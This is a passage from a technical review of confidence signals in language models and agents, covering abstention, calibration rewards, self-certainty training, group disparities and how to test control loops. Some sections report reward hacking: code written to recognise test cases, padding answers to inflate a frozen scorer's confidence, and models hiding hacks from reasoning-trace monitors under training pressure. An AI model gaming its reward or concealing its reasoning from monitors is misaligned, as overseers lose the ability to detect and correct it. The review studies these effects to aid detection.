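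Language models generated the tasks, and GPT-5.4 judged the agents' replies. Three human annotators each rated between 94% and 98% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. The models were all available by May 2026, so newer ones may do better. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models became better at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at stopping.

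### Small risks over a long task

An agent may also be right to trust each step and still be likely to fail somewhere. Suppose every step has a 2% chance of an error that no check detects. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Keeping that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step. A rule that stops the agent when its confidence in a step falls below 95% would not help, because an agent that is correctly 98% confident in every step would never trigger it.

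The errors in a real task are rarely independent, since each step builds on earlier ones. If 2% of steps contain an error, the share of 50-step tasks with at least one error can range from 2%, when the errors fill a few tasks completely, to 100%, when each task contains exactly one. The same step confidence would be well calibrated in both cases. Lin and colleagues prove that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole task.

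They measured the effect with Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. A step counted as wrong if it lengthened the remaining route to the goal, so most of these errors were wasteful rather than dangerous. Multiplying the success rates of the 50 steps gave a 13.9% chance of no wrong step, but the measured figure was 27.4%. The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, but they clustered, so the agent looked less reliable than it was.

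Overconfidence has the opposite effect. On chains of four unrelated questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers. The gap grew to 0.36 to 0.53 when Lin and colleagues multiplied the confidence scores to predict whether all four answers would be right.

A program can avoid the multiplication by asking the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. The table shows how many percentage points this forecast was above (+) or below (−) the actual success rate. HotpotQA runs had at most six steps.

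| Model | Task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four models were much too confident late in the task, though the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts. One likely reason is that successful runs tend to finish early, so most of the runs still going are failing. With Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. The models' forecasts did not fall to match, which helps explain why the step number alone could predict success better than the forecasts on ALFWorld. Llama's forecasts there had an AUROC of 0.293, so they were usually higher for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded.

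An average over all steps can hide this problem. Applying the same correction to Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts at every step reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A developer therefore needs to check calibration separately for early and late steps.

Low confidence often comes too late to be useful. In the ALFWorld runs with an error, the first error came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama, and both models stated about 85% confidence in the wrong action. They later regained the lost progress in about six out of ten of these runs, but completed the task in only 10% and 8% of them, respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder tasks probably also cause more errors and more failures, so the first error may not have caused these runs to fail.

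### Choosing which actions to check

Even an accurate estimate of risk does not settle when an agent should stop, because mistakes differ in how easily someone can undo them. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the expected outcome of intervening with that of continuing:

advantage of intervening = expected utility if the system intervenes − expected utility if it continues

A single confidence threshold would treat two equally likely mistakes the same way, even if one did much more harm. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of opening the wrong file and a 5% chance of emailing the wrong person. Asking the user would prevent either mistake but take two minutes. If opening the wrong file wastes one minute, the expected loss is three seconds and the agent should not ask. If the wrong email takes 100 minutes to put right, the expected loss is five minutes and the agent should ask.

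Agents in *AGENTABSTAIN* did not reliably make this distinction themselves, but the program that runs them can. It can require confirmation for every payment, deletion or message to a new recipient, however confident the agent is. Lin and colleagues note that such coarse limits may reduce the worst harm when finer confidence estimates are wrong. The order of the steps also matters. For example, an agent that confirms a seat on the new flight before cancelling the old one can still stop without leaving the user stranded.

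## What happens when training acts on the signal

Most of the control loops described so far use a signal without changing how the model produces it. Training can reward or penalise the signal itself, and the model then learns to produce whatever signal gets the highest reward. A developer can reward a model for accurate confidence or just for high confidence, and can penalise it for what its reasoning reveals.

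### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtract the squared error of that confidence (its Brier score) from the usual reward:

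reward if right = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward if wrong = −q²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model can change the last term by changing q, and that term is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1.0 earns 0.40. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

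The reward for correctness is necessary too. If training used only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under some other proper scoring rules, this strategy can still score higher than an honest answer, even with the reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, subtracts −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If a model gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly, it earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 it would earn for a deliberate mistake. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average.

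Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked the evidence. Accuracy was about the same with the new reward (62.1%) as with the ordinary one (63.0%). The table compares confidence signals on HotpotQA and on six other question sets not used in training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

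| Reward in training | Confidence signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | Stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary | Token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary | Separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
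| With Brier penalty | Stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The fall in calibration error on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because stating 62% after every answer would also remove almost all of the error. Doing so would give a Brier score of 0.235, only a little worse than the trained model's 0.21. AUROC is better evidence that the model learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but on HotpotQA the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than the trained model did. The new reward's clearest advantage is on the other question sets, where the trained model's AUROC hardly fell.

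It did less well in maths. After training on maths problems, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on maths tests, compared with 0.78 for a separate classifier. Damani and colleagues closed this gap by first training the model on 500 examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty, but the model's accuracy on other subjects was then 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra text in which the model discusses its uncertainty. When the reward-trained model was told to skip that discussion, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the discussion to the ordinary model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

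A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, so a threshold again needs testing on labelled questions from each new task. Damani and colleagues also ran a test that needs no labels. They sampled several answers to a question that has only one right answer, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If a model gives Canberra 0.8 and Sydney 0.7, the total is 1.5, so it must be overconfident in at least one of them. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, but on unfamiliar questions they often exceeded it. A total below 1 does not rule out overconfidence, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

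*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combined reward but also draws on confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Using trained signals to trigger a search

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one model to state its confidence at the end and another to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it was unsure. The first model's reward for stating confidence q was 2q − q² if its answer was right and −q² if it was wrong. Damani and colleagues used the same reward, since 1 − (1 − q)² equals 2q − q².

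Before training, the model had stated more than 50% confidence in 88.5% of its wrong answers. After training, this fell to 3.2%, and accuracy rose slightly. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence also improved calibration, but more than half of the wrong answers still had stated confidence above 50%. With accuracy this low, a model could avoid confident errors by stating low confidence every time, so these figures alone don't show that it learned to recognise its errors. The Brier score from a separate evaluation is better evidence. The trained model got 35.8% right and had a Brier score of 0.166, clearly better than the 0.230 it would have got by always stating 36% confidence.

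This training changed the hidden states at the position of the confidence rating very little. Guo and colleagues infer that the model already had an estimate of its reliability and learned to report it more accurately. Their inference fits the evidence that Gemma stores such an estimate just after its answer.

The marker had a different reward:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
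| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If writing the marker doesn't change the answer, the model earns 3.5p on average with the marker and 7p − 2 without it, so writing it earns more when p is below 4/7 (about 57%). Self-RAG's retrieval token was trained on GPT-4's labels, while the reward for this marker depends on whether the model's own answer is right.

Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% across six question sets after training, but most of the gain may come from formatting. The grader read the answer from a final line, which only 58.9% of responses had before training and 99.9% had afterwards. If the grader marked all responses without that line wrong, accuracy among responses with the line was about 30% before training and 29% after.

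In the full system, a probe on the hidden states around the marker decides whether to search. Together, the marker and the probe flagged about 88% of wrong answers. A probe on the untrained model flagged 86% of that model's wrong answers, so most of the information was available without the training. A written marker is still useful to a program that can read only text.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the signals improved retrieval, using 500 questions from each of five sets. Each system first answered without searching. If its signal triggered a search, it searched once and answered again. The untrained signals came from prompting the original model for a confidence rating or a marker.

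| Trigger | Questions searched | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always search | 100% | 28.4% |
| DRAGIN | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Untrained confidence | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| Untrained marker | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Trained confidence | 48.1% | 43.6% |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |

The 43.6% is the average of the five published scores for trained confidence, though the paper gives an overall figure of 41.6%. Trained confidence did best by either figure, and it searched less often than the trained marker. Every system finished a first answer before it searched, so the test couldn't show the marker's main advantage, which is that a system can search before the model has settled on an answer.

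Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to better control signals, but the system with trained confidence almost certainly also wrote better answers, with or without retrieved text. On Natural Questions, never searching got 29.2% right and always searching got 25.4%. A perfect rule for choosing between those two sets of answers could get at most 54.6%, and only if no question was answered correctly both ways. The trained system got 52.4% while searching on a quarter of the questions. Better timing alone could produce that score only if the choices were nearly perfect and the two sets of correct answers barely overlapped. The untrained signals also triggered far fewer searches, so comparing them with the trained signal doesn't separate the quality of the signal from the amount of searching. A fairer test would give the trained model the same number of searches on randomly chosen questions.

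### Rewarding high confidence

The calibration reward needs an answer key, but several methods do without one and reward the model just for being confident. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called RENT, in which the reward for a response is minus the average entropy of its tokens. The model samples several responses to each question, and training reinforces those with lower entropy than the others.

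Training that shifts probability onto a model's most common answers can raise accuracy if those answers are usually right. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On a second question, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 35% of the time, with the rest spread over other mistakes. If training pushes all the probability onto the most common answer, the model gets the first question right every time and the second wrong every time, so its average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. But both answers now have a probability of 100%, so no threshold on that probability can separate the two questions, as a threshold of 50% would have done before training.

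Prabhudesai and colleagues compared RENT with two controls, a reward for formatting the answer correctly and a random reward. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Before | Format reward | Random reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC | 42.3% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
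| GPQA | 31.1% | 33.8% | 34.2% | 36.5% |

On the four harder tests, RENT did more than teach the model the answer format, but the model had trained on the test questions, without their answers. GSM8K was the only test with separate training questions, and there RENT beat the format reward for three of the six models. Mistral 7B improved by 11 percentage points and the others by about 1 point or less. So the evidence that RENT adapts a model to a particular set of questions is much stronger than the evidence that it improves reasoning in general.

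Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed a similar method called Intuitor. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely:

self-certainty = −(average of log p over all tokens in the vocabulary) − log V

averaged over the positions in the response, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Apart from the constant log V, this is DeepConf's score with the whole vocabulary in place of the top few tokens.

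After training on 7,500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% from training with the correct answers. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the correct maths answers produced no gain there. Most of the improvement in mathematics came very early in training. After ten steps the model scored 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final score of 79.2%.

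Zhao and colleagues also found that the training can fail when a frozen copy of the original model scores the responses. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The easy extra text raised the average self-certainty, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model being trained also did the scoring, so that the scorer was updated too.

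The Intuitor paper then compared self-certainty on right and wrong MATH-500 answers. Self-certainty separated the two better in Intuitor's model than in the model trained with correct answers. This is a suitable test because it directly measures whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues showed only that confidence and accuracy rose together during training, which could happen even if the model ended up equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Intuitor's model was also more confident overall, including when it was wrong, so any confidence threshold set before training would need to be reset.

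Later work suggests that this kind of training does not stay stable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that all methods that base rewards on a model's own signals amplify its existing preferences. This helps at first if the model's confidence matches correctness, but every method the study tested eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. Updating the scorer along with the model therefore probably delays the collapse rather than preventing it. The study still recommends these rewards for adapting a model to the questions at hand, where a short run may be enough. For longer training, it favours outside checks that do not depend on confidence.

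The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for low entropy to be a useful reward. The model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the training questions. Even then, continued training can produce overconfidence and worse reasoning.

A developer can't detect the collapse from the reward or from agreement between samples, because both keep rising as the model becomes more certain of its mistakes. The developer needs a small set of labelled questions, kept out of training, and should regularly measure both accuracy and AUROC on it. A falling AUROC would show that the signal is getting worse even while accuracy improves, as in the example of the two questions. Labelling a few hundred questions costs far less than labelling a whole training set, so this check keeps most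 of the savings that make these methods attractive.

### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

A reasoning trace can also serve as a signal of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. If its reasoning mentions this plan, a person or program monitoring the trace can catch it.

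Penalising the model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and the grader subtracts half a point when the trace mentions it. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, but it scores higher by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the trace. The uncertainty marker's reward encourages disclosure instead, because a wrong answer loses fewer points when the model flags it.

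Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on the reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so its results do not measure Gemini 4 Argon itself.

During the run, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, but words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who monitored only those words would have concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

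If the 26% is a fair measure of the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these figures, the number of openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10%, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. The number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. The trace had become a worse signal, but it was still useful because nearly two-thirds of hacks were visible in the reasoning at the end.

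Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run, though it is only one pair of runs. Hiding the reasoning from the grader is therefore a simple precaution.

Google could detect the change because it measured hacking from the solutions as well as from the reasoning. A developer who relies on reasoning traces needs a similar second measure, such as extra tests that catch code written only to pass the known ones. The useful number to track throughout training is the share of detected hacks that the reasoning mentions. If that share falls, fewer mentions of hacking no longer mean that the model is hacking less.

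## How to tell whether a loop removed errors or moved them

When training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, the model may mention hacking less often without hacking less, so a developer needs a second measure, such as the solutions themselves. Any control loop needs a similar check, because the number of wrong answers can fall for reasons other than a good confidence signal.

### The outcome table

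Take again the model that gets 70 of 100 questions right. The threshold picked out its 40 least confident answers, of which 24 were wrong. Suppose the system now searches on those 40 questions and answers them again, then withholds the ten new answers that still have low confidence. This table follows each question through the loop:

| Before | Right after | Wrong after | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
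| Right | 65 | 3 | 2 | 70 |
| Wrong | 10 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 |

The loop corrected ten wrong answers, made three right answers wrong and withheld two right answers. Twelve answers stayed wrong. Wrong answers fell from 30 to 15, but three of those 15, a fifth, are on questions the model got right without the loop.

Of the remaining wrong answers, six had high confidence and never triggered a search. The other six were still wrong after a search. A better confidence signal might catch the first six, while the others need better search results or a stricter rule for withholding answers.

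Some answers also change by chance. A developer can measure how many by running the original system twice and making the same table from the two runs.

One hundred questions are also too few. If rescues and harms were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3, in either direction, would occur about 9% of the time. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 12, which would almost never happen by chance.

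### Fewer errors through fewer answers

Withholding 40 of the original answers at random would lower the number of wrong answers but not the risk, so fewer errors alone do not show that the signal works.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Risk | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 40 |
| Withhold 40 at random | 42 | 18 | 40 | 30% | 24 |
| Withhold the 40 least confident | 54 | 6 | 40 | 10% | 48 |
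| Search, then withhold ten | 75 | 15 | 10 | 17% | 60 |

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that any single score over all the questions has to assign a value to a withheld answer. Accuracy counts it as wrong, the share of wrong answers counts it as right, and right minus wrong puts it halfway between. Answering every question therefore gives higher accuracy than using the threshold, while withholding answers even at random reduces the number of errors. Comparing methods at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered, avoids this problem.

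### Comparisons that rule out other explanations

Six checks, each aimed at a different false conclusion, help to show whether a confidence signal caused an improvement.

| Check | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Take the same action equally often, on random questions | The signal chose well, when the action would have helped anywhere |
| Run the best fixed policy at the same cost | The loop is worth building, when a simpler system does as well |
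| Shuffle the signal's values between questions | The values matter, when any values with the same spread would do |
| Compute the best possible choices in hindsight | The signal is poor, when no rule could have gained much |
| Choose thresholds on separate questions | The rule will work on new questions, when it only fits the test |
| Charge every cost of measuring the signal | The loop saves time or money, when the measurement uses up the saving |

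Suppose that searching on all 100 questions would rescue 12 answers and harm 11. Before any withholding, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Searches | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 70 |
| Search on 40 random questions | 40 | 70.4 on average |
| Search on the 40 least confident | 40 | 77 |
| Always search | 100 | 71 |
| Hindsight oracle | 12 | 82 |

Nearly all of the gain of seven comes from choosing the right questions. With a better search engine that rescued 20 answers and harmed two, searching on 40 questions chosen at random would also gain seven, so the same gain wouldn't show that the signal works. The oracle, which searches only where a search turns a wrong answer right, could gain 12, so the rule achieved a little over half of the possible gain.

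When a rule has a single threshold, shuffling the scores is the same as acting at random, but it is a separate test when the scores also weight votes or choose among several actions. A stricter test shuffles scores only within each subject. If maths questions get low scores and history questions get high ones, the real scores may beat a full shuffle just because they differ by subject. If they can't beat a shuffle within subjects, a rule that always searches on maths questions would probably work as well.

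Trying many thresholds on the test questions and reporting the best one exaggerates the gain. Even when the threshold is chosen on separate data, the choice depends partly on luck, so Dong and colleagues chose it again in every resample when they calculated their margins of error. Savings can also be exaggerated. In their audit of early exit, Nguyen and colleagues assumed that storing and reloading the reasoning trace added no overhead, so the real savings could be smaller.

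### The risk-coverage curve

A threshold gives one combination of risk and coverage. Moving it through every possible value gives a curve. To draw the curve, a program sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the risk after each one. Suppose five answers, in that order, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
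| Risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |

The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

where r(c) is the risk at coverage c. For these five answers it is about 0.20. A perfect ranking, with both wrong answers last, would give 0.13, and a random ranking would give 0.40 on average.

A low area does not always mean a good signal. A model that is right 95% of the time and has random confidence scores gets an area of 0.05, which is lower than a perfect signal can achieve on the five answers above. Developers should therefore compare signals on the same set of answers. The area also weights all levels of coverage equally, including those nobody would use. If two curves cross, the system with the lower area may have the higher risk at the coverage a user needs.

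The curve is most useful when different users will set different thresholds. Once an operator knows the threshold and the costs, the expected cost at that one point is a better measure. Suppose a person can correctly answer any withheld question for $4. Leaving out the price of the searches, the 100 questions would cost:

| Policy | An error costs $20 | An error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | $600 | $300 |
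| Pass everything to a person | $400 | $400 |
| Withhold 40 at random | $520 | $340 |
| Withhold the 40 least confident | $280 | $220 |
| Search, then withhold ten | $340 | $190 |

If an error costs less than about $2.70, answering everything is cheapest. Searching is cheapest between about $2.70 and $13, withholding the 40 least confident answers is cheapest between about $13 and $40, and passing everything to a person is cheapest above $40. A lower total cost doesn't show that the confidence signal works either. At $20 per error, even withholding answers at random is cheaper than answering everything, because passing a question to a person costs less than the average loss from answering it.

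### Who gets the remaining errors

An average can improve while some people get no benefit. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions come from group A and 20 from group B, and the system withholds the 40 least confident answers without searching.

| Group | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 50 | 2 | 25% | 4% |
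| B | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

Overall risk falls from 30% to 10%, but half of the answers given to group B are still wrong. Group B also gets answers to only 40% of its questions, compared with 65% for group A.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers, models that choose from a fixed set of labels, on five image and text datasets where models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. As the classifiers withheld more predictions, average accuracy on the predictions they still made rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the group that started lowest often improved little or not at all.

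On MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the 50% of examples it was most confident about, instead of all of them, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model identified hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold for answering rose.

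Confident errors cause this. In one set of chest X-rays, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently miss the fluid in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Raising the confidence threshold removes the uncertain predictions for these patients, including correct ones, and leaves the confident mistakes.

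Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a reference that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them without regard to group. In the example above, the reference would randomly keep 54 of the 70 right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Group B would be left with, on average, about 7.7 right answers and 2 wrong ones, for a risk of 21% instead of 50%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

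Training that focused on the worst-performing groups made accuracy more equal across groups before the model withheld any answers, and a confidence threshold then raised accuracy in every group. This training requires knowing each example's group. Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known shortcuts, so their results show that a threshold can widen gaps between groups but don't show how often this happens.

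Later evidence on language models mostly concerns safety refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates varied with the nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation of the group in the request. Among religions, all the models had the highest refusal rates for Jews and Muslims. A higher rate may protect a group if the requests are harmful, but it denies useful help if they are harmless.

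The mix of requests can also create a misleading gap in refusal rates between groups. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic requests and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the requests about one group are toxic and 20% of those about another are, the model will refuse 73% of requests about the first group and 22% of those about the second. After adjusting for the mix, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found gaps of at most 1.16% in the language model Llama-3-8B and 2.16% in Teuken.

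*VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models refused to answer questions about people in images, and found large gaps between groups in two of them. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% of questions about Middle Eastern people, and Qwen2-VL's rates ranged from 35.4% to 50.8% across groups. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. These studies show that refusal rates can differ by group, but a confidence threshold on generated answers needs its own group-by-group test.

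### What people do with expressed doubt

A system can also show its answer with a warning instead of withholding it. Whether this prevents errors depends on what the user does next, so the outcome table should record the user's final answer.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. Some of these answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "It's not clear, but". The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

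| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI answers, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Some with "It's not clear, but" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| Some with "I'm not sure, but" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

First-person doubt significantly raised people's overall accuracy, while the gain from the impersonal wording was not significant. But the phrases were attached to answers at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They apparently made people more careful in general. When a wrong AI answer had no warning, people in the "I'm not sure" group still got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a warning.

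The AI's low accuracy also affects the result. If people kept responding to right and wrong answers as they did, answers that expressed no doubt would help them only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time. For answers that expressed doubt in the first person, that threshold would be about 58%.

A misplaced warning can make people reject a right answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged individual turns in a joint task. Hedges placed only on wrong turns cut acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%. In another version, 69% of the hedges were on wrong turns and the rest were on right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the hedged right turns fell from 87% to 49%. For every 100 hedges, people therefore accepted about 11 fewer wrong turns and about 12 fewer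 right ones.

More detailed warnings are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people medical answers with uncertainty marked for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. No format improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without marking and 61.7% to 64.8% with it. Marking each word raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Marking each step reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a source link from 55.7% to 31.8%, perhaps because the scores made checking seem unnecessary. Each format used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the display alone may not explain the differences.

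In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), 599 people rated right answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the right ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. Seeing refusals did not lead people to rate the other answers as more accurate. A developer who trains a model on satisfaction ratings could therefore reward guessing, just as accuracy tests do.

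Withholding advice can also change whether people follow later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Among people who considered themselves financial experts, this raised acceptance of advice on the last two decisions from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

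The advice was always sound, so better advice cannot explain the difference. But on two decisions with two equally good options, experts in the comparison group who picked one were advised to switch to the other. This may have irritated them and made them less likely to accept later advice. Acceptance also meant switching to the recommended option, which was not always an improvement.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

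Cacioli's battery, in which some models kept nearly every answer and DeepSeek R1 withdrew almost all of them, measures how well a model's choices match its errors. It has 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, the model answers each question, decides whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and then decides whether to bet that it is right. The main score is

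withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

In the example of 100 questions, the threshold withheld 24 of 30 wrong answers and 16 of 70 right ones, so its delta is 80% − 23% = 57 percentage points. Withholding answers at random has an expected delta of zero, and withholding all or none of them also gives zero, so answering less does not in itself raise the score.

The delta is unreliable when a model makes few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points in one area, but its accuracy there was 97.7% on 88 questions, so the delta depends on only two wrong answers. Each model also answered each question just once, and moving Cacioli's cutoffs by five points would change the classification of nine or ten of the 20 models.

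In the sixth area, the model chooses before answering whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A correct direct answer earns full credit, asking for a hint limits the credit to half, and declining earns a quarter. Answering directly is therefore the best choice whenever the model's chance of being right is above 50%, and an accurate model should do it nearly every time. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as a sign that Sonnet monitors its errors but doesn't regulate its choices, but an accurate model that chose well would also answer directly nearly every time.

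The correlation between accuracy and withdraw delta was 0.16, which suggests that the two are nearly unrelated, although Cacioli describes their rankings as largely inverted. The battery is therefore best used alongside accuracy. It cannot replace a test of the actual loop because it contains no search, revision or penalty for delay.

### A protocol for testing a loop

A developer with a few hundred questions and known answers can test a loop as follows:

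1. **Set the costs first.** Decide what a wrong answer, a withheld answer and a second of delay each cost, and what improvement would justify the loop.
2. **Collect realistic questions.** Include some that have no answer, and count abstaining as right on those. For an agent, pair each task it should complete with a similar one it should stop, as *AGENTABSTAIN* does.
3. **Split the questions.** Use one part to choose prompts and thresholds and the other only for the final test. Keep reworded versions of the same question in the same part.
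4. **Run the original system twice and the loop once.** Save every answer and confidence score, including the answers that the loop withholds.
5. **Fill in the outcome table.** Compare the rescues and harms with the changes between the two original runs.
6. **Run the alternatives.** Take the same action on random questions at the same rate, with all the same steps, and run the best fixed policy at the same total cost. If the loop doesn't beat both, use the simpler system.
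7. **Repeat the table for each group and subject.** Small groups need more questions. Thirty answers without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%.
8. **Read the harms and the most confident surviving errors.** If many have the same cause, such as an outdated document or a common misconception, add a check for that cause that doesn't depend on confidence.
9. **Test with users if they make the final decision.** Randomly assign people to versions with and without the loop, and measure their decisions rather than their satisfaction.
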